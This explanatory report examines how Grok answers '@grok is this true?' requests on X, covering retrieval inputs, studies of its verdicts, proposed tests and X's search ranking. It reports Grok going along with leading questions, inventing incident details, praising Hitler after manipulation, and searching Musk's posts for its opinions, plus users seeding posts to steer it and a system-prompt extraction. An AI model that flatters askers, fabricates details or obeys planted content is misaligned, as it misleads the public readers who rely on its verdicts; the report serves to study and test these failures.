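# Using live X posts as evidence in a public fact-checking chatbot

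## How Grok answers a request to check a post on X

X, called Twitter until 2023, is a social network where people publish short public posts and reply to one another in threads. Grok is X's chatbot. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing and can therefore answer questions in ordinary prose. Since March 2025, people on X have been able to ask whether someone else's post is true by writing "@grok" in a reply to it. Grok's account then answers in the same thread, where anyone can read it. Here, "queried post" means the post being checked, and "verdict" means Grok's public answer that a claim is true, false or mixed.

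### Who runs Grok, and who can ask it

One company controls Grok, the network it searches and the rules by which that network ranks posts. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, a few months after he bought Twitter (now X), and xAI released Grok that November. xAI merged with X's parent company in March 2025. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July. On 4 October 2026, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The company now trades as SpaceX Super Intelligence, although its legal name was still SpaceXAI LLC in mid-October.

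Most research on Grok predates these changes and refers to xAI. It also covers older models. Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 in July 2025, and Grok 4.7 came out on 21 September 2026.

Access to the tagging feature has changed several times. On 7 March 2025, Musk wrote, "Just reply to a post with @grok!" (reproduced in KOCPC, 2025). The feature was free at launch and had few restrictions, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues), a study of three months of public exchanges with the chatbot, reports that the feature opened to all users later, in early August 2025, with tighter limits for people who did not pay. xAI did not disclose those limits.

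In March 2026, Grok stopped answering questions that free users asked in posts, as Futurism's *Chopping Grok* reported. Users without a subscription instead got an automated message recommending one, at 8 or 38 euros a month, according to El Español's *Adiós al "Grok, esto es cierto?"* (2026). Neither X nor Musk explained the change at the time, and the newspaper could only guess that the cause was the volume of requests or their cost. This paywall is separate from the "High Demand" notice described in Roboin's *Why Grok shows “High Demand” and how to fix it* (2026), which turns users away from Grok in general at busy times.

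The terms changed again on 12 October 2026, when the company announced a single subscription for all its products. The free tier in SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) includes limited "daily access to Grok". It is unclear whether this restores free tagging, because the announcement describes the paid allowance as covering the Grok apps, the Grok tab on X and the coding tool Cursor.

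### One request from start to finish

An X user who wants Grok to check a post can reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Mei and colleagues found that, in 2025, users asked Grok about a rumour that President Donald Trump had died in office.

The reply that tags Grok contains no claim itself, so the model needs the post above it, and often the posts above that one, to know what to check. Only 37% of the 41,735 exchanges that Mei and colleagues sampled began with a direct reply to the opening post. In 57%, the user tagged Grok deeper in the thread, after other people had replied. The median request came 7.8 hours after the opening post.

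Grok can then "decide whether or not to search" public posts on X and the web, according to X's help pages. It may answer a question about a familiar conspiracy theory from its training, but it needs to search to check a death reported that morning. If it searches, it sends queries to X and the web, receives text, and uses that text to write its answer. The posts it receives depend on the search tool and its sort order.

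Grok answers in a reply from the @grok account, often in fewer than 450 characters, as Czopek (2025) noted for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At launch, X presented the feature as instant. Grok does not always answer, and in the autumn of 2025 it replied to about 62% of the posts that tagged it.

The search step, called retrieval, finds documents or posts and gives them to the language model while it writes. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside the model and does not store documents for it to consult later. xAI (2025) states in its answers to consumers' questions that a trained model no longer accesses its pre-training data. The model therefore cannot look up the source of something it learned, and it has no information about events after its training data ends unless retrieval supplies it.

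From the start, Musk presented real-time access to X as what set Grok apart, calling it "a massive advantage over other models" in a post that Fortune (2023) quoted. The claim is fair with regard to speed. But a language model with retrieval cannot observe an event directly, so its answer can be no better informed than the text it retrieves and its prior training allow.

### The four inputs to a verdict

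A verdict can draw on the model's training, the thread, web pages and other posts on X. The rumour of the president's death shows how much these four sources differ.

Grok's training gives it background, such as the president's age or how the White House usually announces bad news, but not information about whether he died this morning. Mei and colleagues found users arguing with Grok over answers that were wrong because of gaps in its knowledge of current events. In some of these arguments, Grok then retrieved newer information. xAI also concedes that public training data sometimes includes misleading or false information, which Grok may repeat.

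Some of that training material comes from X, which says it may give the developer public posts, along with data on likes and reposts, for training. A false claim on X can therefore reach a verdict through either Grok's search results or its training. If Grok found the false post in a search, deleting the post or excluding it from the results solves the problem. If the model learned the claim during training, deleting the post doesn't help, and the remedy is to retrain the model or give it better evidence when it answers.

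The thread supplies the claim, the wording of the question, and anything other users have said above it. This context can influence Grok's answer without adding any evidence. Mei and colleagues describe a user who first had Grok explain the idiom "birds of a feather flock together" and then asked how it applied to the people mentioned in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. The first question set up the second but provided no evidence about what any of those people had done.

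Web pages include news reports, official statements, court records and the work of professional fact-checkers. For a rumour that a president has died, web pages are the best of the four sources. Every large news organisation would report the death within minutes, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence against the rumour. It would be much weaker evidence against a claim about a fire in a small town or an arrest an hour ago.

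Other X posts are the fastest input and vary the most in reliability. A search on the rumour might return posts from the White House, a reporter standing outside a hospital, and several hundred people repeating what they have just read. For an event a few minutes old, there may be few other sources.

The verdict also depends on the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which can change how it treats the material it finds. In February 2025, when users asked for its reasoning, Grok's output included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer acknowledged that an employee had made the change and said the company had reversed it. Czopek recounts that in July 2025 xAI instructed the model to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". The same search results could lead to different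 verdicts before and after such an edit. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders can follow some of the changes.

### Community Notes and paid verification

X has two kinds of markers that a reader or chatbot might take as a sign that a post or account is reliable, but they are based on very different things.

A Community Note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, that appears under a post and adds context or a correction. X users write the notes and other users rate them. The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch and took its present name in November 2022. The software groups raters by how similarly they have rated notes in the past, and displays a note only once people who usually disagree have both found it helpful. A note with a thousand approving ratings from one political camp can therefore stay hidden,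 while one with far fewer ratings from both camps is displayed. This rule makes it harder for one faction to publish a note by outnumbering other raters. It also leaves many posts without a visible note, so a missing note is weak evidence of whether a post is true.

Paid verification is the blue checkmark beside an account's name. Twitter once gave it free to public figures, journalists and institutions whose identity it had confirmed, and many readers still take it that way. The checkmark now comes with a subscription. Under the plans SpaceXSI introduced in October 2026, the cheapest tier that includes it costs $8 a month and also offers creator tools and fewer advertisements. The checkmark shows that someone pays for the account, so an anonymous account that posts rumours for a living can have one that a careful local reporter lacks.

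### How often people ask

Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts tagging Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Grok's account posted a marketing video on 27 August that drew more than 78 million views, and requests ran well above their usual level until 1 September. Over the three months of the study, the average was about 23,000 requests an hour, or roughly 3.9 million a week.

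Studies differ on how many of these exchanges are requests to check something. Mei and colleagues classified 21.7% of the exchanges they sampled as fact-checking, second only to general questions. They allowed an exchange to fall into more than one category and used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to do the sorting. Its labels agreed well but not perfectly with those of human coders. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found a much lower share. It identified 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests made between February and September 2025 to Grok or Perplexity, a rival chatbot that also answered on X. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Such requests are common by either count. Indicator, reporting on an earlier version of that work, noted that "@grok is this true?" was the most frequent message to Grok in its first six months on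 the platform.

All of these figures come from before the paywall of March 2026, and the volume may have fallen a good deal since.

### Why a public reply differs from a private chat

A wrong answer in a private chat misleads only the person who asked, and that person can ask again. On X, the question is often part of a public argument. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok. They found that politics, wars and vaccine disputes were among the most frequent subjects, and that users asked Grok to judge between the parties. In Mei and colleagues' sample, Grok's most common role after general source of answers was advocate, where a user calls on it to support one side. The asker may already be sure of the answer and want an opponent or an audience to see it.

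Grok's replies usually reach a small audience. Half had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that opened those conversations had a median of 39,304. The mean for Grok's replies was 147 views, so a minority are seen far more than the rest. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, against 0.78 in the other study, which suggests that their sample leans towards popular threads. Even in that sample, human users' replies drew more likes and answers than Grok's. Grok's replies averaged more only in quote posts, with 0.68 per reply against 0.55 for human users, and the margins of error overlap.

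Quotation matters more than one would guess from the view count, because it carries an answer beyond its thread. Users sometimes quote an earlier Grok post to win a new argument instead of asking again. Screenshots also spread an answer, but without any later correction. The original reply usually stays up too. Two days after collecting their sample, Mei and colleagues could still retrieve 85% of Grok's replies, and in most cases where a reply had disappeared, the user's question had too. An answer that was reasonable in the morning can therefore still be visible in the evening, after the facts have changed.

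People take these answers into account. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that fact-checks by language models made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in comparable studies. If readers trust a wrong verdict to a similar degree, it will make their beliefs less accurate by a similar amount.

### Where the evidence comes from

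The evidence pool for a claim is everything Grok could retrieve about it at a given moment, on X and on the web. For a rumour on X, much of that pool may be posts repeating the rumour. People tend to ask Grok hours after the opening post, in threads that many thousands have already seen, and by then others have had time to repeat the claim in their own words. A search for evidence about the president's death will return those repetitions along with anything a witness or an official has written, and the text of a post alone doesn't show which kind it is.

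Some X users also want Grok to give a particular answer. Anyone promoting a false story benefits if Grok confirms it, and they can post supporting claims where Grok may find them, in the thread or in search results. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler in public replies, Musk said it had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". False claims posted in good faith do the same harm if the model treats them as evidence. When Musk asked X users that summer for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training Grok, the replies included claims, sincere or not, that second-hand smoke is not real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths.

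## Finding out which evidence a verdict rests on

When Grok gives a wrong verdict that matches a false X post, the error may come from that post, from a news site that ran the same story, from the model's training, or from the way the user worded the question. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, argues that Grok is prone to giving false fact-checks because it draws on public posts, and viral posts are sometimes false. This common explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that an X post caused any particular error. Filtering X posts helps only if they were the cause, so anyone designing a procedure around them should first find out how much they affect verdicts.

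### What an outsider can see

Grok's public replies are short. They may name a news outlet or contain a link, but often do neither. On Grok's own website, grok.com, a separate pane shows the web pages and X posts behind an answer.

The API (application programming interface), a paid service that lets developers' software send questions to the model, gives the most detail. According to xAI's developer documentation page *X Search*, the response lists every search the model makes on X under the name of the function it used. A tester can see whether Grok searched by keyword, searched by meaning, looked up a user or fetched a whole thread. The response also contains citations and a count of the posts fetched. In the documentation's example, two searches returned 44 posts and three user profiles. Some of those posts may have been duplicates, since a post that turns up in two searches counts twice.

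None of this shows which post changed the answer. Grok could fetch 44 posts and write the same answer it would have written without them. Citations don't settle this either. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. GPT-5 cited at least one web address in 97.8% of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often and came third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a link between citing sources and being right, but a citation clearly doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

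### What Grok cites, on X and elsewhere

The best support for the premise comes from *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which collected chatbot conversations that users had chosen to share publicly. Of the 14,415 Grok conversations, 8,242 included sources. X was the most cited site, with 40,624 references against 12,507 for Wikipedia. Most of the other leading sources were newspapers and magazines such as the *New York Times*, *Forbes* and *The Guardian*.

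These conversations took place on grok.com between December 2024 and October 2025 and cover every kind of question. Some questions, such as what people think of a new film, should be answered with X posts. The figures show that Grok can rely heavily on X, but not that it does so when someone asks whether a post is true.

Other evidence suggests that Grok's verdicts rest on established sources. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced a public tracker of the posts that draw the most English-language fact-check requests to Grok. Mantzarlis wrote that the tracker confirms that Grok "continues to rely on mainstream sources" that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters. This would be surprising if X posts supplied most of the evidence.

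The tracker, however, has no field for sources. For each post it gives the number of requests, one representative Grok reply and any Community Notes, and it sorts the replies into true, false and mixed by their wording. Mantzarlis states the finding in the article's introduction without a percentage or a method of counting, so it is best read as an informed observation by someone who has looked at many replies. It shows that Reuters and Wikipedia appear in them, but not how often or what else Grok had retrieved.

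Two smaller pieces of evidence support his view. Columbia Journalism Review described a test in which Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute asked Grok-2, an early version, about upcoming elections in Germany. The "overwhelming majority of sources" it cited were official websites or mainstream outlets. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 war in the Middle East, Grok missed some manipulated images but got others right and cited professional fact-checkers.

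These findings don't necessarily conflict with the citation counts from grok.com, because the questions and products were different. The sources named in an answer also may not include everything that influenced it. For example, Grok could mention Reuters in an answer shaped by forty X posts. The public evidence only partly supports the premise, and it doesn't establish how often an X post decides a verdict.

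### How often public answers name a source

Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted how often Grok's public answers give any support. Their paper is mainly about how many doubted posts are true (about half, going by Grok's own true and false verdicts), and the sourcing figures are in a footnote.

Wack and Warren took a 10% random sample of replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". This gave 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts. The sample excludes users who asked "source?" or "is this AI?" and most people writing in languages other than English. Wack and Warren then dropped posts that had since disappeared and posts that were themselves replies. That left 36,675 requests, and they had recovered Grok's answer to 30,390 of them.

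Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, read each queried post with the request and Grok's reply, and labelled the verdict, the type of dispute and the sourcing. An answer went into the top sourcing category if it contained a link or named a specific outlet, fact-checker, document or institution. Answers with only phrases such as "reports say" or "searches show" went into a second category, and bare assertions into a third.

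Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% pointed to unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. For about 70% of answers, a reader could not tell from the answer itself whether it rested on a news agency's report or a stranger's post.

The reliability of these shares depends on the labelling. Two people independently coded the verdicts in 100 randomly chosen answers as true, false, mixed or declined. They agreed with each other on 84% of the answers and with Claude on 74%. Most of the disagreement was over which answers were mixed. When both members of a pair chose true or false, they agreed at least 95% of the time. But the coders checked only the verdicts, so the sourcing figures rest on Claude's labels alone. Spotting a link or a newspaper's name is probably easier than judging whether an answer is mixed, though some cases will still be doubtful.

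The categories also limit what the figures can show about X. A link to an anonymous post and a link to a court judgment both count as a source. So does the name of an institution, whether or not Grok retrieved anything from it. An answer saying that NASA had announced no such mission would go into the top category even if Grok had never looked at NASA's website.

The share of answers with a source depends a good deal on the setting. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 gave at least one web address in 88.1% of its answers, but their prompt asked for sources. People who want Grok to check a post on X often ask only whether it is true. An operator could probably get the model to cite sources in considerably more of its public replies by telling it to name its main source, which would make later checks much easier.

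### Four causes that look alike

If Grok says a false post is true, it may have retrieved another false post, misapplied a true report, invented a detail or gone along with the person asking. Each cause leaves a different sign, even though the answer can read the same in all four cases.

If Grok repeated a false post, the details in its answer should appear in an earlier post on X. A matching unusual number or misspelt name is better evidence of this than a matching general claim. Even a close match doesn't prove that Grok used the post, because Grok and the person who wrote it may have drawn on the same article. The evidence is stronger if the verdict changes when the search leaves that post out.

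Alt News warns about this cause in general but doesn't trace any of its own examples to a false post in Grok's search results. In one example, from May 2025, Grok said that a video probably showed India shooting down a Pakistani jet. Alt News found that the clip was unrelated to the conflict and might have come from a video game. Grok's answer named two news outlets, India TV and Oneindia, as having reported the shootdown, so removing every X post from the search might not have changed the answer.

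A true report applied to the wrong picture or claim is harder to spot, because checking the report confirms it. The same week, X users shared a video, saying it showed the port of Karachi after an Indian attack. Grok's reply identified it as probably showing the aftermath of Indian missile strikes on Bahawalpur and Muridke. Both governments had confirmed those strikes, but the footage came from Philadelphia, where a plane had crashed on 31 January. The reply mentioned a "DUNKIN" sign in the picture but treated it as a possible stray frame. Readers can recognize this error when the cited reports are accurate but none of them refers to the picture or claim in question.

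Errors of this kind are common in ordinary news questions too. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models to sort 1,497 wrong answers from their six chatbots. In 32.7% of them, the chatbot had used a relevant source that gave different details. For example, when asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, chatbots gave the 10–12% figure from English-language reports instead of the 7% in the BBC Hindi article. In another 38.8%, the chatbot had found nothing useful. These shares are rough, because the three models all gave the same label in only just over half the cases. The test also can't show how often false posts cause errors, since its questions came from BBC articles, not rumours.

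Details that a chatbot invents have no earlier source. In July 2025 a user asked Grok about a video of a driver hitting a scooter rider and then coming back to hit him again. Grok said that it happened at Bharat Chowk in Bhadohi, Uttar Pradesh, on about 23 July, and that police had used security footage to arrest the driver. The incident happened in Jammu on 27 July. If a similar incident took place in Bhadohi that week, Grok applied a real report to the wrong video. If nobody can find one, Grok probably made it up. Alt News doesn't say which happened, and the case shows that a wrong answer alone does not identify the cause.

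Repeating the question can help show whether a detail came from a source. An invented place or date is likely to change between answers, while a detail from a source should recur as long as the search finds that source. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and conflicting answers about the war. Answers can also conflict because the news has changed, so the repeats need to be close together.

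To check whether a chatbot is simply agreeing with the asker, a tester can ask "is this true?", "this is fake, isn't it?" and "this is real, isn't it?" about the same post. If the verdict changes with the wording, it isn't based on the evidence. The thread can influence Grok's answer in the same way. In September 2025 a lawyer posted a video of an Indian politician reciting a Sanskrit hymn and joked that all members of parliament should have to recite the Preamble to the Constitution. When a user asked Grok what she was reciting, it said the Preamble.

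Suzgun and colleagues tested a related weakness by adding a false detail to questions about real events. Grok 4's accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%, still the best result among the four chatbots tested this way. It pointed out the false detail only 59% of the time. The test used 100 questions, all in English, so it gives only a rough idea of how often Grok would make this error on X. The paper also describes how this error can combine with bad retrieval, when the chatbot accepts the user's account of what happened and then searches for material that fits it. A leading question may therefore cause Grok to find a false post it would not otherwise have found.

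A chatbot is sometimes right to give way to a user. In the Jammu case, an Alt News journalist replied with the correct location and a police statement, and Grok corrected itself. Grok may have changed its answer because of the police statement or because someone had objected. To tell which, a tester would have to object to a correct answer without offering evidence.

### Switching X search on and off

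The most direct way to measure the effect of X posts is to have the chatbot check the same claims with and without them. Suzgun and colleagues ran this kind of test for web search as a whole, using 25 questions a day about news from the United States and Canada. Grok 4 averaged 0.8 errors a day with search and 12.2 without it, the largest difference of any chatbot tested. Because the test switched off all web search, it can't show what X posts in particular contribute.

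The documents a model gets can matter more than whether it can search. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models, none of them Grok, on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Web search helped moderately, and giving the models PolitiFact's own summaries helped much more, partly because the summaries came from the same people whose ratings the models had to predict. The result is still a reason to test a restricted version of X search as well as the full one.

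A tester could run the experiment through the API, using equal numbers of claims from X that later proved true and false. The tester would give each claim to the same Grok model, in the same words, under three conditions: web search only, web search with full X search, and web search with X search limited to chosen accounts or to dates before the rumour began. The tester would run all three conditions at the same time, because search results can change within an hour, and repeat each run several times, because the model picks its own search terms and its answers vary.

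Grok may not search X even when it can, so the tester should record the number of searches in each run. The fair comparison is still between all the runs in one condition and all the runs in another. Grok may search X more often when a claim is difficult, so comparing only the runs in which it searched X with those in which it didn't could make X search look worse than it is.

The limits on X search apply to keyword searches and searches by meaning, but xAI notes that they don't apply when Grok fetches a thread. A run limited to twenty reliable accounts could therefore still include hundreds of replies from other accounts. The tester can make a thread fetch less likely by pasting in the text of the queried post instead of a link, and should set aside any run whose record shows one. Date limits work only in whole days, so they can't separate a morning's first reports from that afternoon's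 rumours.

The following numbers are invented to show how to read the results. Suppose a tester runs 40 false claims and 40 true ones five times each, for a total of 400 runs per condition. Assume for simplicity that Grok always answers either true or false.

| Invented example | Wrong about false claims | Wrong about true claims | All wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X search off | 24 of 200 (12%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 74 of 400 (18.5%) |
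| X search on | 44 of 200 (22%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 64 of 400 (16%) |
| X search limited to 20 chosen accounts | 26 of 200 (13%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 56 of 400 (14%) |

With X search on, Grok calls false claims true 44 times, compared with 24 when it is off. X posts therefore account for a net 20 of the 44 errors, and most of the others would have happened anyway. Turning X search off would avoid those 20 errors, but Grok would wrongly reject 30 more true claims, perhaps because the news had not yet reached the web. In this example, the best choice is to search a limited set of accounts.

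The percentages are less exact than they look, because five runs of the same claim are not independent. The 20 extra errors might all come from four rumours that Grok got wrong every time it could search X and right every time it couldn't. The tester would then have found four cases in which X posts mattered, which is useful but a weak basis for predicting what will happen with the next rumour. Testing more claims would help more than repeating the same ones.

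The same set-up can help separate the four causes. If a false post caused the error, the error should disappear when X search is off. An error caused by a misapplied news report will usually remain, since Grok can still find the report on the web. Adding a second wording of each question would show how much the verdict depends on the asker's wording, and comparing the repeats would show which details keep changing.

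Turning X search off does not remove all X content, because news articles quote posts and Grok's training data includes them. The difference between results with X search on and off measures only the effect of searching X directly, so it may understate the platform's full influence.

### Why the API is not the public bot

A Grok model tested through the API may behave differently from the account that answers people on X. An early version of *@Grok Is This True?* compared both with human fact-checkers. On a sample of 100 posts, the public bot's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 64.0% of the time. The API versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly from the rate among the fact-checkers.

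Several things could make the public bot answer differently from the API. Suzgun and colleagues note that xAI publishes separate system prompts for Grok on X, on grok.com and in voice mode, and that parts of these prompts apply only to certain kinds of question. The public bot also answers inside a thread, below other people's arguments, and may use a different model or search settings. A tester can copy the thread into the API and add the published prompt, but cannot confirm that everything else is the same.

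An effect measured in the API may therefore differ in size on X. A partial check is to compare the public bot's existing answers to the same posts with the API's answers from the same hours. If the two usually agree when X search is on, the test is probably informative about the public bot too. If they often disagree, only the company that runs Grok can measure the effect on X, by switching off X search for a random share of public requests and comparing the verdicts.

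## Searching X: how likes, recency and paid verification decide what is read

Each X search returns only a handful of the matching posts, and the rules for choosing them can decide which side of a dispute Grok reads. X wrote those rules to help people find interesting posts, but Grok uses the results as evidence. An experiment that only turns X search on and off does not isolate the effect of these rules.

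### The four search functions

xAI's documentation, updated on 10 October 2026, lists four functions that Grok can call to search X. A user might ask Grok, for example, whether a bridge in a small town has collapsed, as a post claims.

With keyword search, Grok can look for posts that contain the town's name and the word "bridge", and sort them by X's own ranking (Top) or by time (Latest). Semantic search finds posts with a similar meaning, so it could also return a post that says "the crossing is in the river". User search finds accounts, such as the local sheriff's office, by name or description. Thread fetch retrieves a post with the posts above it and the replies below it.

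Keyword search will miss a correction that uses other words, such as "Route 9 is open both ways". Semantic search is more likely to find it, but does little to distinguish a claim from its denial, because both are about the same thing. User search returns profiles, which may include an impostor with a similar name and help only if Grok then reads those accounts' posts. Thread fetch is a good way to find objections, because people who doubt a post often say so in a reply. But it needs a starting post, and the objections may be under a different one.

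A search through the API doesn't examine pictures or videos in the posts it finds unless a developer turns that on. If a resident answers the rumour with a photograph of the intact bridge and the word "Really?", a text-only search gets almost nothing from the best evidence available. The documentation covers only the API, so it doesn't show whether the company has turned this on for the public bot.

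### What the model decides for itself

A developer can limit a search to 20 accounts or exclude 20, though not both in the same request, and can set a range of dates. The model decides the rest, namely which functions to call, how many searches to run, what words to use in each query and how to sort the results.

xAI's current documentation gives no default order and no limit on the number of posts per search. Older descriptions do. In July 2025, simonw (2025), the GitHub account of the programmer Simon Willison, published Grok's reply to a request for the full instructions for its search tool. That is the model's own account, and language models can misstate their instructions. A later description, dated 17 February 2026, appears in elifuzz's *grok* (2026), an unofficial collection of system prompts.

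| Setting | July 2025, recited by Grok | February 2026, unofficial copy | October 2026, company documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default order of keyword search | Top | Top | Not given |
| Posts returned by default | 10 | 3 | Not given |
| Most posts per search | Not given | 10 | Not given |
| Minimum relevance score in semantic search | 0.18 | 0.18 | Not given |
| Thread fetch | Not listed | Listed | Listed |

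The two older columns agree on the order and the threshold, which makes it less likely that Grok made them up. Both describe past settings, which may have changed again since. Today's limit can't be inferred from the 44 posts in xAI's example of two searches, because that count includes parent posts, quoted posts and every post in a fetched thread.

If the older descriptions are right, Grok's searches returned Top results unless it specified Latest. The threshold of 0.18 removed posts the system scored as too distant from the query, but neither description explains the scale, so it's impossible to tell how strict the threshold was.

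The keyword tool described in July 2025 also accepted many operators, which are short codes that narrow a search. With them the model could require a minimum number of likes, limit the search to one account, or set a time window to the second, which is much finer than the whole-day limits available to developers. The sample query in the description, a search for pictures of puppies and kittens, set a minimum of ten likes. That is a sensible way to find good pictures, but in a search about a bridge that may have fallen five minutes ago, it could exclude every eyewitness post because none has had time to get ten likes.

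Restricting a search to one account can matter even more, because it excludes posts from every other account on X. Also in July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's views when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject. Willison (2026) recorded one such query on his weblog. It restricted the search to posts from Musk's account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so searched for its maker's views. The company then changed the system prompt to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. The users had asked for opinions, but the same search operator is also available for fact-checks.

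X's search system detects the language of a query and gives priority to posts in that language. If Grok searches in English for an accident in a Hindi-speaking town, it may find secondhand posts from people abroad and miss posts by residents.

### How a sort order acts as a source weight

A source's weight is how far its report should move the estimated probability that a claim is true. A careful designer would base the weights on reliability, but a search with a cut-off first gives zero weight to every post it leaves out, however reliable its source.

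Say that 1,000 posts on X discuss the bridge. Of these, 970 repeat that it has collapsed and 30 correct the claim, some with photographs. If Grok read ten posts drawn at random, it would expect to see 0.3 corrections on average. The probability of seeing none is

(970/1000) × (969/999) × … × (961/991) ≈ 0.74.

So about three times in four, ten randomly chosen posts would all agree on something false. With three posts, the default in the February 2026 description, the figure is about 91%. Grok would have to read about 73 random posts to have a 90% chance of finding at least one correction.

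A Top search returns the highest-ranked posts, not a random sample. If the ten highest-ranked posts all repeat the claim, a search that returns ten contains no correction, however often Grok runs it. Rewording the search slightly may not help much either, since the same popular posts are likely to come back. Three Top searches that return the same ten posts are no better than one, whereas thirty posts drawn at random would miss every correction only about 40% of the time.

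The ranking can also favour a correction. If one of the 30 corrections comes from the state's transport department and has 20,000 likes, Top will probably put it near the start of the results, and Grok will read it every time. So whether Top improves or worsens a verdict depends on who posted a correction and how much attention it drew.

### Engagement

Engagement means the things people do with a post, such as liking it, replying to it, reposting it or quoting it. X explains how it uses engagement in search in X's *Search Recommendations*, an undated help page. For a Top search, the system gathers about 500 candidate posts, scores them, and keeps the best 50. Since the bridge has 1,000 matching posts, about half would drop out before the scoring. The formula is

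score = 1 × engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance.

The engagement score depends partly on the author, on any pictures or video, and on whether the subject is trending. The health score reflects spam reports, blocks and breaches of X's rules. Relevance covers how well the post matches the query, along with its age and its author's network. Machine-learning models produce all three scores, so engagement isn't simply a count of likes.

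The weights are hard to interpret because X doesn't give the scales of the three scores. If each ran from 0 to 1, engagement would count about 32 times as much as relevance. A dramatic false post about the bridge with 0.9 for engagement, 0.7 for health and 0.8 for relevance would then score about 1.27. A correction with 0.3 for engagement, 0.9 for health and 1.0 for relevance would score about 0.78. The correction's better match to the query could not make up the difference, because relevance adds at most 0.031.

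No part of the formula measures whether a post is true. The engagement model gives a like, a reply, a repost and a quote a weight of 1.0 each, clicking on a photo 0.5, and lingering on a post 0.1. X mentions no adjustment for what a reply says. If that is the whole rule, someone who replies "this is false, I'm standing on the bridge" helps the false post as much as someone who likes it.

When Twitter moved the Top tab from time order to relevance order, its engineers used the probability of engagement as a stand-in for relevance, because a company can record billions of clicks and likes but can't easily observe whether a reader learned something true. This probably works well for people searching for jokes or football highlights. But many people respond to a disputed news report because it is alarming, funny or suits their side, before anyone knows if it is accurate.

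Whether Grok's search tool uses this formula is undisclosed. It is also unclear whether its results are personalised to the person asking. According to a newer edition of X's *Search result FAQs*, Top results depend on the searcher's activity and the accounts they follow. When Grok searches, the searcher could be a neutral account, the @grok account or the person who asked. If it's the person who asked, two people could ask the same question about the same post and get answers based on different evidence.

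### Why the published feed code doesn't settle it

X has published a good deal about how it ranks posts, but mostly for the For You feed, the stream of recommended posts people see when they open the app, rather than for search. In August 2026, Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X had released the code that ranks and filters this feed, including the weights. X did not release the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. In an older release, X had at least named a "light ranker" that its search index used to rank posts.

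JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's account of the feed code, shows why the feed's numbers don't carry over to search. The feed system estimates the probability of about sixty things a particular viewer might do with a post, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. These weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to likes or reports a post has already received, so the weight of 234 against a report doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, as some people concluded. The search formula gives likes and replies equal weight.

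The feed can still affect search indirectly. People mostly like and repost what they have seen, and the feed determines much of what they see. A post that the feed shows widely will collect engagement, which Top then uses. Nature Asia (2026) summarised a study in *Nature* of nearly 5,000 X users, which found that the For You algorithm demoted traditional news media. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found the feed prioritised engagement above everything else.

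If news organisations lose exposure in the feed, their posts probably also collect fewer likes and rank lower in Top search results. This is an inference, since neither study measured search results. Both studies also looked at feeds in general, so they don't establish whether false claims spread faster than true ones in the first hours after an event.

The feed may help lesser-known witnesses, because its code can lift a post towards fifteenth or sixteenth place if the post has had fewer than 1,000 views and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. A resident's photograph of the bridge could get its first readers that way. X describes no similar feature for search.

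### Recency

Latest avoids most of this. It lists matching posts from newest to oldest, regardless of likes, and X says it applies only a general filter, which removes spam, protected and deactivated accounts.

Latest sorts posts by when they were posted, which may have little to do with when the author learned anything. Someone who copies the bridge rumour ten hours after it began has a newer post than the engineer who inspected the bridge at noon. A video of an accident from three years ago also counts as new if someone uploads it now.

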